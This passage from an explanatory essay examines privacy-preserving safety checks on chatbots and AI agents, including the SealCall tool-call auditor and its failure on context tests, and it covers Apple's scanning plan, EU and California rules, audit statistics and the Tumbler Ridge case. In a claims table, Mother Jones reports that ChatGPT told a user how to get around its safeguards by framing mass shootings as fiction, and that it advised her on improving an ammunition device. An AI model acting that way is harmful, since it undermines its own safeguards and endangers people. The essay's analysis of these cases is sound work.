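The program determines what leaves the sealed area. One program might send Maya's mother only the type of concern, while another might send a reviewer the whole transcript. Attestation proves which program is running, but someone has to read the code to find out what it does.

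The hardware's protections can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from sealed areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the company running the data centre has. A provider might therefore be able to read Maya's conversation by attacking its own machines.

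### Under encryption

With homomorphic encryption, a user's phone could encrypt the numbers 3 and 4 and send them to a server. The server could add them without decrypting either one and return the encrypted sum, which the phone would decrypt to get 7. Since a classifier consists largely of additions and multiplications, a server could in principle run one on an encrypted conversation.

The provider can't read the result, though. Maya's phone has the key, so it has to decrypt the score and determine whether to alert anyone. Giving her mother the key would not solve this, because the same key normally decrypts both the score and the data the phone sent.

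### What SealCall can do

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that uses homomorphic encryption to audit AI agents, which are programs that act for someone through tools such as email and calendars. Each action an agent proposes, such as sending an email, is a "tool call".

In one example, a company lets an agent read internal prices but tells it to send a customer only the public quotation. To judge whether an email breaks this rule, an auditor needs to know the agent's instructions, the email's recipient and contents, and where the contents came from. Sending all that to an outside auditor could expose the internal prices, even if the auditor blocked the email.

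SealCall divides the work between three domains:

- The agent execution domain runs the agent and supplies the proposed call and the history before it.
- The user control domain contains a trusted controller, which reads this material, holds the secret key and decides whether the call goes ahead.
- The audit service domain does the encrypted calculation, but has neither the key nor the power to release a call.

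The controller selects the relevant text and turns it into a list of numbers, much as Clio does with its summaries. It encrypts the list and sends it to the auditor, which holds encrypted lists for known unsafe calls. The auditor multiplies the new list by each example, number by number, and adds up the products. A higher total means the two calls are more alike. The controller decrypts the totals and blocks the call if the highest reaches a threshold. The version that Luo and colleagues timed used lists of 256 numbers and 16 unsafe examples.

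Luo and colleagues tested the method on 1,252 tool calls from public records of agents, of which 535 were unsafe. Its mean F1 score was 0.840. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and the score is low if either precision or sensitivity is low. SealCall's result corresponds to precision of about 85% and sensitivity of about 83%. SealCall also wrongly flagged 11% of the safe calls.

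In this test, 43% of the calls were unsafe. If only 0.15% were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1% and an F1 of about 0.02.

The encryption itself did not reduce accuracy. In 760 comparisons, SealCall and the alternative classifiers made the same decisions with and without it. Encrypted scoring was roughly 9,000 times slower, taking 0.176 seconds instead of about 19 millionths of a second. Including text preparation but not network delays, the average total was 0.66 seconds, which a chatbot user might hardly notice.

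### How far SealCall is from judging a conversation

SealCall is much further from understanding a long conversation than its F1 score suggests. Luo and colleagues also tested a classifier that used only the tool's name. When they set both systems to flag about 10% of safe calls, this classifier scored 0.846 and SealCall 0.812. The tool's name is evidently a strong clue in this test, and Maya's conversation has no comparable clue.

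SealCall also failed a test of whether it accounts for context. The researchers wrote 80 scenarios in which the proposed call stayed the same but a change in the instructions, such as a different authorised recipient, made it safe or unsafe. Each scenario had four versions. SealCall didn't judge all four correctly in any scenario, whereas random guessing would be expected to do so in about five.

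SealCall selects history by looking for earlier passages that share details with the proposed call, such as an email address. This wouldn't connect Maya's lost friend with her question about never coming back. A comparison with 16 examples also can't do much to establish whether she was joking. A full language model might do better, but it performs billions of multiplications for each word, while SealCall performs about 4,000 for each call.

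For a chatbot, it would be simpler for SealCall's controller to calculate the score itself, which it could do almost instantly because it has already read and prepared the text. Luo and colleagues want to send the calculation out because a specialist auditor can keep its examples up to date, but a chatbot provider could send updated examples to the phone instead. SealCall also doesn't hide the text from whoever runs the agent, so a provider that ran both the chatbot and the audit could still read everything.

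### Apple's plan for photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced a detailed design for checking photos that users were about to upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The check would run on users' phones and look for known images of child sexual abuse. Organisations such as America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) would supply fingerprints of those images.

Apple's NeuralHash software would calculate a perceptual hash of each photo, a fingerprint meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The phone would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list, but could not decrypt the list or determine whether the photo matched. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher".

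Each matching photo would give Apple one share of a key for that account's vouchers, and Apple would need about 30 shares to reconstruct the key. The shares work like points on a graph. Two points determine a straight line, but a line through only one point could run in any direction. Apple used a curve that took about 30 points to determine, so with fewer matches it could decrypt none of the vouchers. Phones would also send some fake matches so that Apple couldn't count the real ones below the threshold.

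Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could decrypt the matching vouchers, which contained small copies of the photos. An employee would look at these copies before Apple closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

The threshold protected people from false accusations. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matched by mistake, and the mistakes were independent. Someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of a single false match and almost no chance of 30.

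Privacy groups, researchers and customers objected, and Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. It abandoned the plan in December 2022.

At the same time, Apple had announced another feature, which was closer to an alert about Maya. Software on a child's phone would detect nude images in messages and warn the child. If a child under 13 went ahead anyway, it could notify a parent. Critics feared that these notices would expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents. Apple dropped the notices before releasing the feature, now called Communication Safety, and let children choose whether to message someone they trusted. A reader quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) distinguishes Communication Safety, which tries to protect children from nude images, from European scanning proposals, which aim to catch adults who share abuse images.

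### Why meaning is harder to check than a known image

Apple's software only had to check whether a photo was a copy of one on a list that somebody had already judged illegal. The answer doesn't depend on who has the photo or why. There is no equivalent list of sentences that show someone is suicidal, because the same sentence might come from Maya, from a novelist or from a pupil changing schools.

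Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the EU's police agency, scanned text for about 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns. They say that using a list like this on everyone's phones would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

Apple's threshold would not work well for conversations either. Maya hinted at suicide once, so a system that required 30 hints would miss her. The threshold would also give less protection against false alarms, because false flags on text tend to recur in the same account. A novelist writing a book about suicide might get more than 30 flags in a week.

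*Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter with 594 signatories by December 1, warns that all widely used perceptual hashes for matching known images are considerably less precise and secure than their makers first claimed. It cites recent research on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash.

### The case against scanning on the device

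Abelson and colleagues mainly object that on-device scanning is easy to expand. Once every phone has the software, only a policy decision keeps it from searching for other material a government dislikes. An update could extend it from photos to text. They note that Britain, Australia and the European Union already have laws that could force companies to change what their scanners look for.

Users would have little chance of noticing. They can't inspect the images used to make the fingerprints, because possessing those images is illegal in many countries, and outsiders can't easily examine phone operating systems. Scanning could also reach notes and photos that people never meant to share, without a warrant or any suspicion against them. Abelson and colleagues therefore compare it to wiretapping everyone.

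They also worry about people close to the user, such as a violent partner who misuses the scanner. They say that designers of child safety systems need to consider "queer kids who need privacy", and that the analysis applies whoever receives the warning, including a parent.

Apple had tried to answer some of these objections. It promised to include only fingerprints supplied by child safety organisations in at least two countries, to use the same list worldwide, and to refuse government requests to add other material. It also planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, so users could check that their list matched everyone else's. These measures would have made secret changes harder, but they wouldn't have helped if a law required Apple to widen the search.

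Supporters of scanning argue that abuse goes undetected without it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that collects reports of abuse images, wrote in 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and protects privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* cites European Commission figures showing that reports of newly created abuse material rose more than 200-fold in three years, and reports of grooming rose twelvefold. Reports may have risen faster than abuse itself, and the growth in new material is a weak argument for matching, because matching finds only known images.

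The objection is weaker for chatbots. Abelson and colleagues compare scanning against a baseline of encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read. Most chatbot providers can already read everything, so a check on Maya's phone would improve her privacy if it replaced the provider's own checks. But a classifier would be even harder to inspect than a list of fingerprints, because nobody could list everything it might flag. A provider could introduce one to detect suicidal talk and later update it to detect teenagers who say they are gay.

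### Where Europe stands

The European Union has argued for more than four years about scanning private messages between people. In May 2022, the Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have included scanning encrypted messages on people's devices. Parliament rejected that part, and national governments later did too, according to Rudl (2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

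A temporary EU law let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, and the law lapsed on April 3. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. In July, the EU restored the law until April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

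One of Parliament's proposals for the temporary law tried to separate risk from content. Under the wording in the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, software that scans text could detect patterns that suggest possible abuse but must not be able to "deduce the substance" of a message. This may work for fixed phrases, but it is hard to see how it could work for a hint like Maya's, because software can't recognise the danger without interpreting what she meant.

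Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent law. National governments and the Commission want to keep voluntary scanning. Parliament wants searches limited to known images and particular suspects, with a judge's approval. By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law.

That agreement now looks less secure. Reuter (2026) reported on December 2 in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the national governments, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. The scientists' letter urges negotiators to reject indiscriminate scanning. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland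 to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation wants a deal "without delay" and has told the Irish government that children's safety is at risk. The next negotiating session is due on December 8. If it fails, the temporary law will continue to apply.

### Chatbots that promise not to read

Some AI providers already promise that they can't read what users write. Confer, a chatbot that Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike launched in December 2025, runs its models in trusted execution environments. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, uses sealed servers that Apple designed to keep out its own staff, including engineers fixing a fault.

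Other services make narrower promises. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts stored conversations so that Proton can't read them, but Proton's servers process the readable text while Lumo writes its answer. Saoirse, an assistant from the security company Dorcha, passes users' messages to other companies' models through a gateway in a trusted execution environment. *Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025) describes software that Dorcha built to disguise private details before a message leaves the user's phone. The software might change the name of Maya's friend from Mary to Lily, then change it back in the reply. The company running the model would still read the rest of the conversation.

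Whistledown looks for names, places and numbers, not for signs of danger. The company running the model could still notice that someone was hinting at suicide. But the gateway can also hide details such as the user's internet address, so the company might be unable to identify the user and warn their family.

In November 2025, OpenAI announced a long-term plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that nobody but the user could read them, not "even OpenAI". It also said that automated systems would look for safety problems, and that a small team of reviewers might still see the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. The encryption and the human review are compatible only if the software can release a conversation from encryption when it detects a serious danger. Maya's privacy would then depend on how often the software raises false alarms, as well as on the encryption.

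A provider that can't read conversations can still train its chatbot to respond well to a crisis, and can run a classifier that shows a helpline number. It could also send alerts without a reviewer, but in the earlier example of a million users, 53% to 88% of those alerts would be false, depending on the threshold. A second, more capable model inside the sealed area could check the classifier's decisions, as a reviewer does now, and release only the type of concern.

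Of the three technologies, a trusted execution environment currently seems the most practical, because it can run models large enough to consider a whole conversation. It could also make outside testing easier. If the provider published the program and its models, researchers could run thousands of invented conversations through an exact copy and see which ones triggered an alert. Unlike Common Sense Media's testers, they could tell whether the system had missed a danger or the alert email had failed to arrive. But if the system missed the danger in a real conversation like Maya's, nobody could find out why unless she chose to share it.

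## What can a regulator learn from counts and audits?

In principle, a regulator could use a few figures about the whole system to check whether a chatbot company notices most teenagers like Maya, without reading their conversations. California will start collecting figures in 2027, but it requires only one number, which reveals little about how well a company detects danger.

### What California will collect

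California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes customer service bots, simple voice-activated speakers and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

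The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so Maya's chatbot could fall under the law even though she opened it for chemistry homework. Trade groups led by TechNet complained about how broad the definition is. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, says that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots.

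Companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From July 1, 2027, they must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year on:

- how many times they issued such a referral in the previous calendar year;
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts;
- their protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions.

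The office must post data from these reports online. The reports can't include identifiers or personal information about users. Software can count the referrals it shows, so nobody has to read a conversation. If an app with very few users reported a single referral, it might still expose someone whose friends knew she used it, though adding a little noise to the count would prevent that.

The law also limits the report to the listed items. A company could describe its error rates as part of its detection protocol, but it doesn't have to. The company must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the listed items don't include the resulting measurements.

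According to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Outside auditors would have checked the companies' compliance, and the companies would have published summaries of the audits. TechNet's coalition argued that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit. The final law dropped both counts and the audits.

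The count of times the chatbot brought up suicide is probably the greater loss, because it would have measured the product's behaviour. A count of referrals depends on both that behaviour and how distressed the users are.

It is also unclear who will check the reports. The state health department expected its existing staff to collect and publish the data required by the July version. People can sue over violations that injure them, but they would struggle to show that an inaccurate annual total had injured them.

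### The bill that would have counted more

Assembly Bill 1988 would have required companies to look for any "credible crisis expression". It defined this as a user's statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, as determined through "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". This definition is broader than SB 243's referral rule, which covers only suicide and self-harm.

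After one such statement, the chatbot would have had to warn the user and offer contact details for 988, the American crisis line. After another within 72 hours, it would have had to stop responding until someone at the company had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The company's policy could include notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities".

If the software had treated Maya's question about never coming back as credible, she would have seen the warning. Because she then said she was joking and returned to chemistry, she probably would not have faced a pause or a review. A teenager who kept talking about suicide would have lost access to the chatbot, and a stranger would have read the conversation.

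From 2028, companies would have reported every credible crisis expression they detected, the length and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response. A pause could end only after a human review, so its length would have shown roughly how long the user waited for one. SB 243 has no equivalent. The report would still have left out dangers the software missed.

The Assembly passed the bill. According to *AB 1988* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker GovBuddy, the bill's author, Gail Pellerin, then had three Senate hearings cancelled in June 2026, including the final one. The bill appears to have gone no further.

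### Two companies with the same total

Suppose two companies, Alder and Larch, each report 18,985 crisis referrals in a year. At both companies, 0.15% of users are at risk, and each user the software flags gets one referral.

Alder has 10 million users and a high threshold, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%. Larch has about 1.7 million users and a lower threshold, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

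| | Alder | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals reported | 18,985 | 18,985 |
| Users | 10,000,000 | 1,674,900 |
| Users at risk | 15,000 | 2,512 |
| At risk and referred | 9,000 | 2,261 |
| At risk and missed | 6,000 | 251 |
| Not at risk but referred | 9,985 | 16,724 |

Alder misses 40% of its users at risk, while Larch misses 10%. Larch also shows a hotline to many more people who don't need it, but that does little harm. If both companies used the same flags to alert parents, Larch's false alarms would matter much more. A regulator can't tell from the reported total how many users at risk each company misses, how many false alarms it raises, or how much harm those false alarms do.

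Dividing by the number of users could make the comparison more misleading. Alder issues 1.9 referrals per 1,000 users and Larch issues 11.3. A newspaper that ranked companies by this rate might call Larch six times as dangerous as Alder, even though the share of users at risk is the same at both companies and Larch finds more of them.

Real totals will be even harder to compare. SB 243 counts referrals rather than people, so if Maya had sent five worrying messages, one company might have counted five referrals because it showed her a hotline each time, while another might have shown it once and counted one. The reporting rule also doesn't specify whether a company with users around the world should count only referrals for users in California. A total based on a crisis banner like Anthropic's would include people writing fiction, because the banner appears for fiction too.

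Year-to-year changes in a company's own total are also hard to interpret. The total could fall because fewer users are in danger, because the company lost customers, or because its classifier got worse. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT named a hotline less often after the teen version launched. A similar change in real conversations would lower the total even if users were just as distressed as before.

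If the public treats a high total as a sign of a dangerous product, companies will have a reason to raise their thresholds. Some people who need a hotline would then not see one.

### Figures that would help

A few more figures would let a regulator tell Alder from Larch.

| Figure | What the company should publish |
|---|---|
| Users covered | How many accounts it checks, with separate totals for under-18s and teenagers linked to a parent |
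| Definitions | What counts as a danger, and whether totals count messages, conversations or people |
| Missed cases | Sensitivity, its margin of error and how the company measured it |
| False alarms | Precision, separately for referrals and alerts |
| Delay | The time from the first clear sign of danger to the arrival of an alert |
| Human reading | How many users' conversations reviewers read, and how many of those users were not in danger |

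The company should publish its slowest alert times along with the average and median delay. If nine alerts take 30 minutes and one takes three days, the average is almost eight hours and the median is 30 minutes. A parent couldn't learn from either figure that one warning in ten came far too late.

The definitions matter most when a regulator compares companies. A company that counts only explicit plans will usually report better sensitivity than one that tries to catch hints, because plans are easier to recognise. Its results could look excellent even if it missed everyone who, like Maya, only hinted.

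The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online services that moderate content with software to publish indicators of the software's accuracy and possible error rate. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for content that users post, and a crisis referral in a private chat probably falls outside them. California could adopt a similar requirement, but it would have to change the rule that limits what SB 243 reports may include.

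### What OpenAI reported about teenagers

Companies can also publish figures voluntarily. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026), teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

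These figures reveal no individual's conversations, and they are useful to anyone worried about overuse. But an average can hide a small group of very heavy users, and even 2% of 10 million teenagers would be 200,000 people.

The figure for break reminders also lacks a comparison. Many chats end within any given five minutes, with or without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by randomly withholding it from some conversations and comparing how soon conversations ended with and without it.

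Time spent is a poor measure of danger. Someone who uses a chatbot for three hours may be revising for an exam. About twenty minutes into a homework session, Maya mentioned never coming back, and her evening would have looked ordinary in these statistics.

Reuters mentions no figures for parental alerts that OpenAI sent, delayed or missed. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* presents the findings as early progress on ChatGPT for Teens, alongside a new tool for planning college applications. Common Sense Media published its criticism of the alerts on the same day. To judge that dispute, parents needed to know how many alerts OpenAI had sent and how quickly they arrived, not how long teenagers spend on ChatGPT.

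### Checking the figures

A company that publishes its sensitivity is assessing its own work, so someone else needs to check the figure. Outsiders can do this without making conversations public, but methods that expose less private text also tend to reveal less about missed cases.

Test accounts expose no real user's words. A tester writes the conversation, knows what danger it contains and can measure how long the alert takes. But invented conversations may be unlike real ones, and a company may recognise the testers. Common Sense Media's test also showed how easily the tester and the company can end up arguing about whether the accounts were set up properly.

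A regulator could reduce that problem by giving every company the same secret set of labelled conversations. The results would be easier to compare, but they would still depend heavily on which conversations were chosen, as they did for Verily's crisis filter.

Another option is to let approved researchers study real data. They would apply with a specific question, work on a locked-down computer and take away only results that someone had checked for private details. The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study certain risks. Researchers may ask questions that the company would rather avoid, and they can compare its figures with the underlying records.

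Outside researchers depend on the data the company supplies. If they get only counts and labels, they can check the arithmetic but not whether the classifier labelled Maya's conversation correctly. The three outside groups that studied Claude's users had a similar problem, because they received no transcripts. Giving researchers transcripts means that more strangers read private conversations.

The most direct check is for outside auditors to read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. They can use the flagged ones to estimate how many alarms were false, but they need the unflagged ones to estimate how many dangers the software missed. Almost all unflagged conversations come from people who were never at risk.

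At Alder, the 6,000 people the software missed are among almost 10 million unflagged users. An auditor who read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would expect to find about six missed cases. If the auditor found six, Alder's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 80%, even if the auditor knew how many of the flagged users were really at risk. To find 100 missed cases, the auditor would have to read the conversations of about 166,000 people.

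The auditor could read less by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 80% of the missed cases are among the 1% of unflagged users with the highest scores. Nearly one in 20 people in that group would be a missed case, so reading the conversations of 1,000 of them would find about 48. The auditor would then adjust the estimate for the number of users in each group.

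This works well for near misses but not for dangers that the classifier doesn't recognise. A conversation in which a teenager uses a new code word may score as low as one about football. The auditor would still need a random sample of the lowest-scoring conversations, and might read thousands without finding a dangerous one.

A language model could read the conversations first, inside a trusted execution environment, and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. That would reduce the intrusion, but the auditor's model might make the same mistakes as the company's. Whoever does the reading, the auditor has to draw the sample, because a company that chose it could leave out embarrassing cases.

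### California's new audits

California brought back outside audits in a second law. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text the governor signed on September 10, 2026, companies that allow children to use companion chatbots must have a child safety audit by January 1, 2029. Companies that launch a chatbot later must have the audit before release. They must all repeat it every two years, and also before any major change that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many smaller companion apps.

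Auditors must have access to all the documentation they reasonably need. The company may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Their report must describe the company's safeguards and the tests of whether they work.

The law does not require auditors to sample conversations. They could satisfy it by confirming that Alder has a crisis protocol, follows it and has tested it, without learning that Alder misses 40% of users at risk. A good auditor would probably want to know the miss rate, but the law doesn't ensure that anyone calculates it.

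The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit report. California's attorney general will receive a fuller summary and can obtain the report itself "for cause", although the company may redact trade secrets and private information. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised and aggregated audit data, but the final law has no such provision.

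The legislature wrote two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill about registering AI auditors. The bill became law on September 9 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), so the version written to accompany it should apply if AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027. That version doesn't require the audit report to describe the auditor's methods or what the auditor examined, so the attorney general may find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

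Families may find some of the failures that audits miss. From July 2027, companies that allow children must accept incident reports from outsiders, and by 2028 the attorney general must give consumers a way to submit complaints about companion chatbots. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which went to a Senate committee in February, would create a similar reporting system. A parent whose child attempted suicide without any alert knows about a case missing from the company's totals. These reports can't show how common such cases are, because many families will never learn what their child wrote, but auditors can use them to decide where to look.

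### When an alert preserves the conversation

The same California law, known as Adam's Law, also sets rules for alerts. From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It cannot notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child. If it does notify the parent, it must tell the child. It must also warn children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be told about signs of danger.

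These rules would improve on OpenAI's current process, in which the company doesn't promise to tell a user like Maya about an alert. But her single hint, which she then said was a joke, might not count as an imminent threat.

An alert under this rule also reduces the child's privacy. After the company notifies a parent, it must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, and it can't delete the child's account during that time. The records could help an auditor or a court find out what went wrong, but anyone who can lawfully demand them or break in could also read the most sensitive conversations.

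Maya's mother, whose alert mentioned only a risk of suicide, might be able to ask for the words that the alert left out. The law says that these rules don't prevent a parent from requesting a child's personal information under California's consumer privacy law. How much a parent could get about a 15-year-old would depend on the privacy law.

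## When should a warning go to the police, and does the content stay private afterwards?

A chatbot company needs stronger grounds for warning the police than for warning a parent. A parent can start by asking a question, whereas police officers may arrive armed and can search a house, make an arrest or take someone to hospital against their will. In 2025 OpenAI decided that it did not have strong enough grounds to warn the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who later killed eight people.

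### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. People at the company reviewed the conversations and discussed whether to tell the police, as Lior recounts. They decided against it and banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. That spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

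Some of the facts are settled, but the most damaging claims about ChatGPT's replies are not.

| Claim | How well established |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police | OpenAI confirms it |
| Van Rootselaar opened a second account | OpenAI confirms it |
| ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it | The magazine Mother Jones reported it, quoting unnamed sources |
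| ChatGPT told her she could get around its safeguards by calling mass shootings fictional or hypothetical | Mother Jones reported it |
| ChatGPT answered requests for violent sexual fantasies | An allegation in the lawsuits |
| OpenAI was negligent | An allegation that no court has decided |
| A report to the police would have prevented the shooting | Unknown |

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has suggested that OpenAI may have had a chance to prevent the attack. According to Mother Jones (2026), local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. That could have made them take a report from OpenAI more seriously, since two weak signs from different sources can add up to a strong one. But they might have responded to it the same way they had to the earlier signs.

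The ban itself protected nobody for long. Van Rootselaar learned from it that OpenAI had noticed her, but no one else did, and she was free to start again under a new account.

### OpenAI's threshold, before and after

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might refer a case to law enforcement if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, the company said that Van Rootselaar's conversations had not met its threshold for referral.

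Later in February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made the test more flexible. A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. The company said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

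The old test depended on whether a threat was "imminent". Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a reviewer in June could have correctly judged that no attack was imminent, even though the user later killed people. Dropping the requirement of a target, method and time helps in a case like this one, but it also covers many more people who write angrily or obsessively about violence and will never hurt anyone. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it refers to the police under the new rules, or how many of those reports were justified.

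The threshold covers only danger to other people. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Under that policy, Maya's question about never coming back could lead to an alert to her mother but not a referral to the police.

### The case for a legal duty

OpenAI set both thresholds itself, and no law clearly required it to report Van Rootselaar. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts should consider extending therapists' duty under *Tarasoff* to AI companies. A company with special knowledge of a serious danger and the ability to act on it would then have to take reasonable steps.

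*Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (Lior) proposes a narrow duty to report. The duty would apply only after software had flagged a user and a person had reviewed the case, and it could start with the most serious and credible threats. In June 2025, there had been both a flag and a human review.

Lior also argues that the duty would fit chatbot companies more easily than it fits therapists. A therapist who gives a warning has to break a strict professional promise of confidentiality, while an AI company in the United States has made no comparable promise and faces no comprehensive federal privacy law.

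This seems to me the weakest part of the case.

Most of the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed rated chatbot conversations as highly sensitive or sensitive, and someone who has no therapist may confide in a chatbot for the same reasons others confide in a therapist. The law's failure to protect these conversations therefore doesn't show that people care less about them.

A more convincing argument for a duty to protect is that it could give courts simpler questions to decide. Lawsuits against AI companies often claim that the chatbot is a defective product, which leads to disputes over whether software is a product and why a model gave a particular answer. Under a duty to protect, a court could instead ask who at the company saw the warning signs, what they knew, and what they did next.

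Lior applies this to *Gavalas v. Google*, which a father brought in March 2026 after his son Jonathan killed himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and Google never restricted it. But a flag is only a classifier's output, and the case for a narrow duty depends on whether anybody at Google read the conversations. The danger was to the user himself, so Lior suggests that adults might name an emergency contact, as they now can with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact.

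### Four objections

**Words are weak evidence of intent.** Even clinicians predict violence badly, and a company's reviewers are not clinicians and can't question the user. Lior accepts this and would limit the duty to cases that a person has already judged serious. That helps, but hindsight will distort how courts apply it. A jury that knows about the shooting will read the June conversations differently from a reviewer who had perhaps dozens of similar accounts to review that week. A fair court would want to see those other accounts too.

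**Police would receive too many false reports.** Most parental alerts are false, and the share would be even higher for police reports because attackers are far rarer than people with suicidal thoughts. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one user in a million each week, a service with 900 million weekly users would send 900 mistaken reports a week. Companies that feared lawsuits would also report doubtful cases to protect themselves. Supporters of a duty can reply that it requires only reasonable care, so a company would not be liable for every attack it failed to foresee. Legislators could strengthen that reply by protecting companies that decide in good faith, whether or not they report.

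**A duty to warn would push companies either to stop reviewing conversations or to monitor everyone.** If a company is liable only for what its reviewers know, it can avoid liability by employing no reviewers. Lior expects courts to reject this deliberate ignorance. But if courts hold companies responsible for what they should have known, the safest policy for a company is to scan every conversation and keep the results.

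One possible compromise is to follow American law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find but not to search for it. Requiring searches could also create a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally restrict a company that chooses to search its own servers, but if the law forces the company to search, a court may treat it as an agent of the government. The search might then be unlawful without a warrant, and prosecutors could lose the evidence. The compromise works only while companies have their own reasons to search, and it doesn't cover someone who plans an attack with a model running on a home computer.

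**A police visit can do harm.** School monitoring has led to a child's arrest over a joke and to dozens of involuntary hospitalisations. Someone in a mental health crisis may panic when officers arrive, and officers who expect an armed attacker may be quicker to use force. Lior responds that a company could sometimes take other steps, such as restricting the account or contacting someone the user has chosen.

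That flexibility leaves it unclear whether restricting an account is enough, which is what OpenAI did in June 2025. If a ban counts as reasonable care, the duty would have changed nothing in Tumbler Ridge, and if it doesn't, companies will call the police in most serious cases. In *Tarasoff*, the patient had an identifiable victim whom the therapist could have warned instead. But when a user writes about attacking an unnamed school, or people in general, the company has almost nobody to tell except the police.

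On balance, a narrow duty to report threats against other people to the police, triggered by human review, seems defensible as long as someone publishes how many reports it produces and what happens to them. Nobody has yet shown that reports from chatbot companies reduce violence.

### A joke and a diary

Anthropic has reported several users to the police, and the reports show how differently the same company can treat the content.

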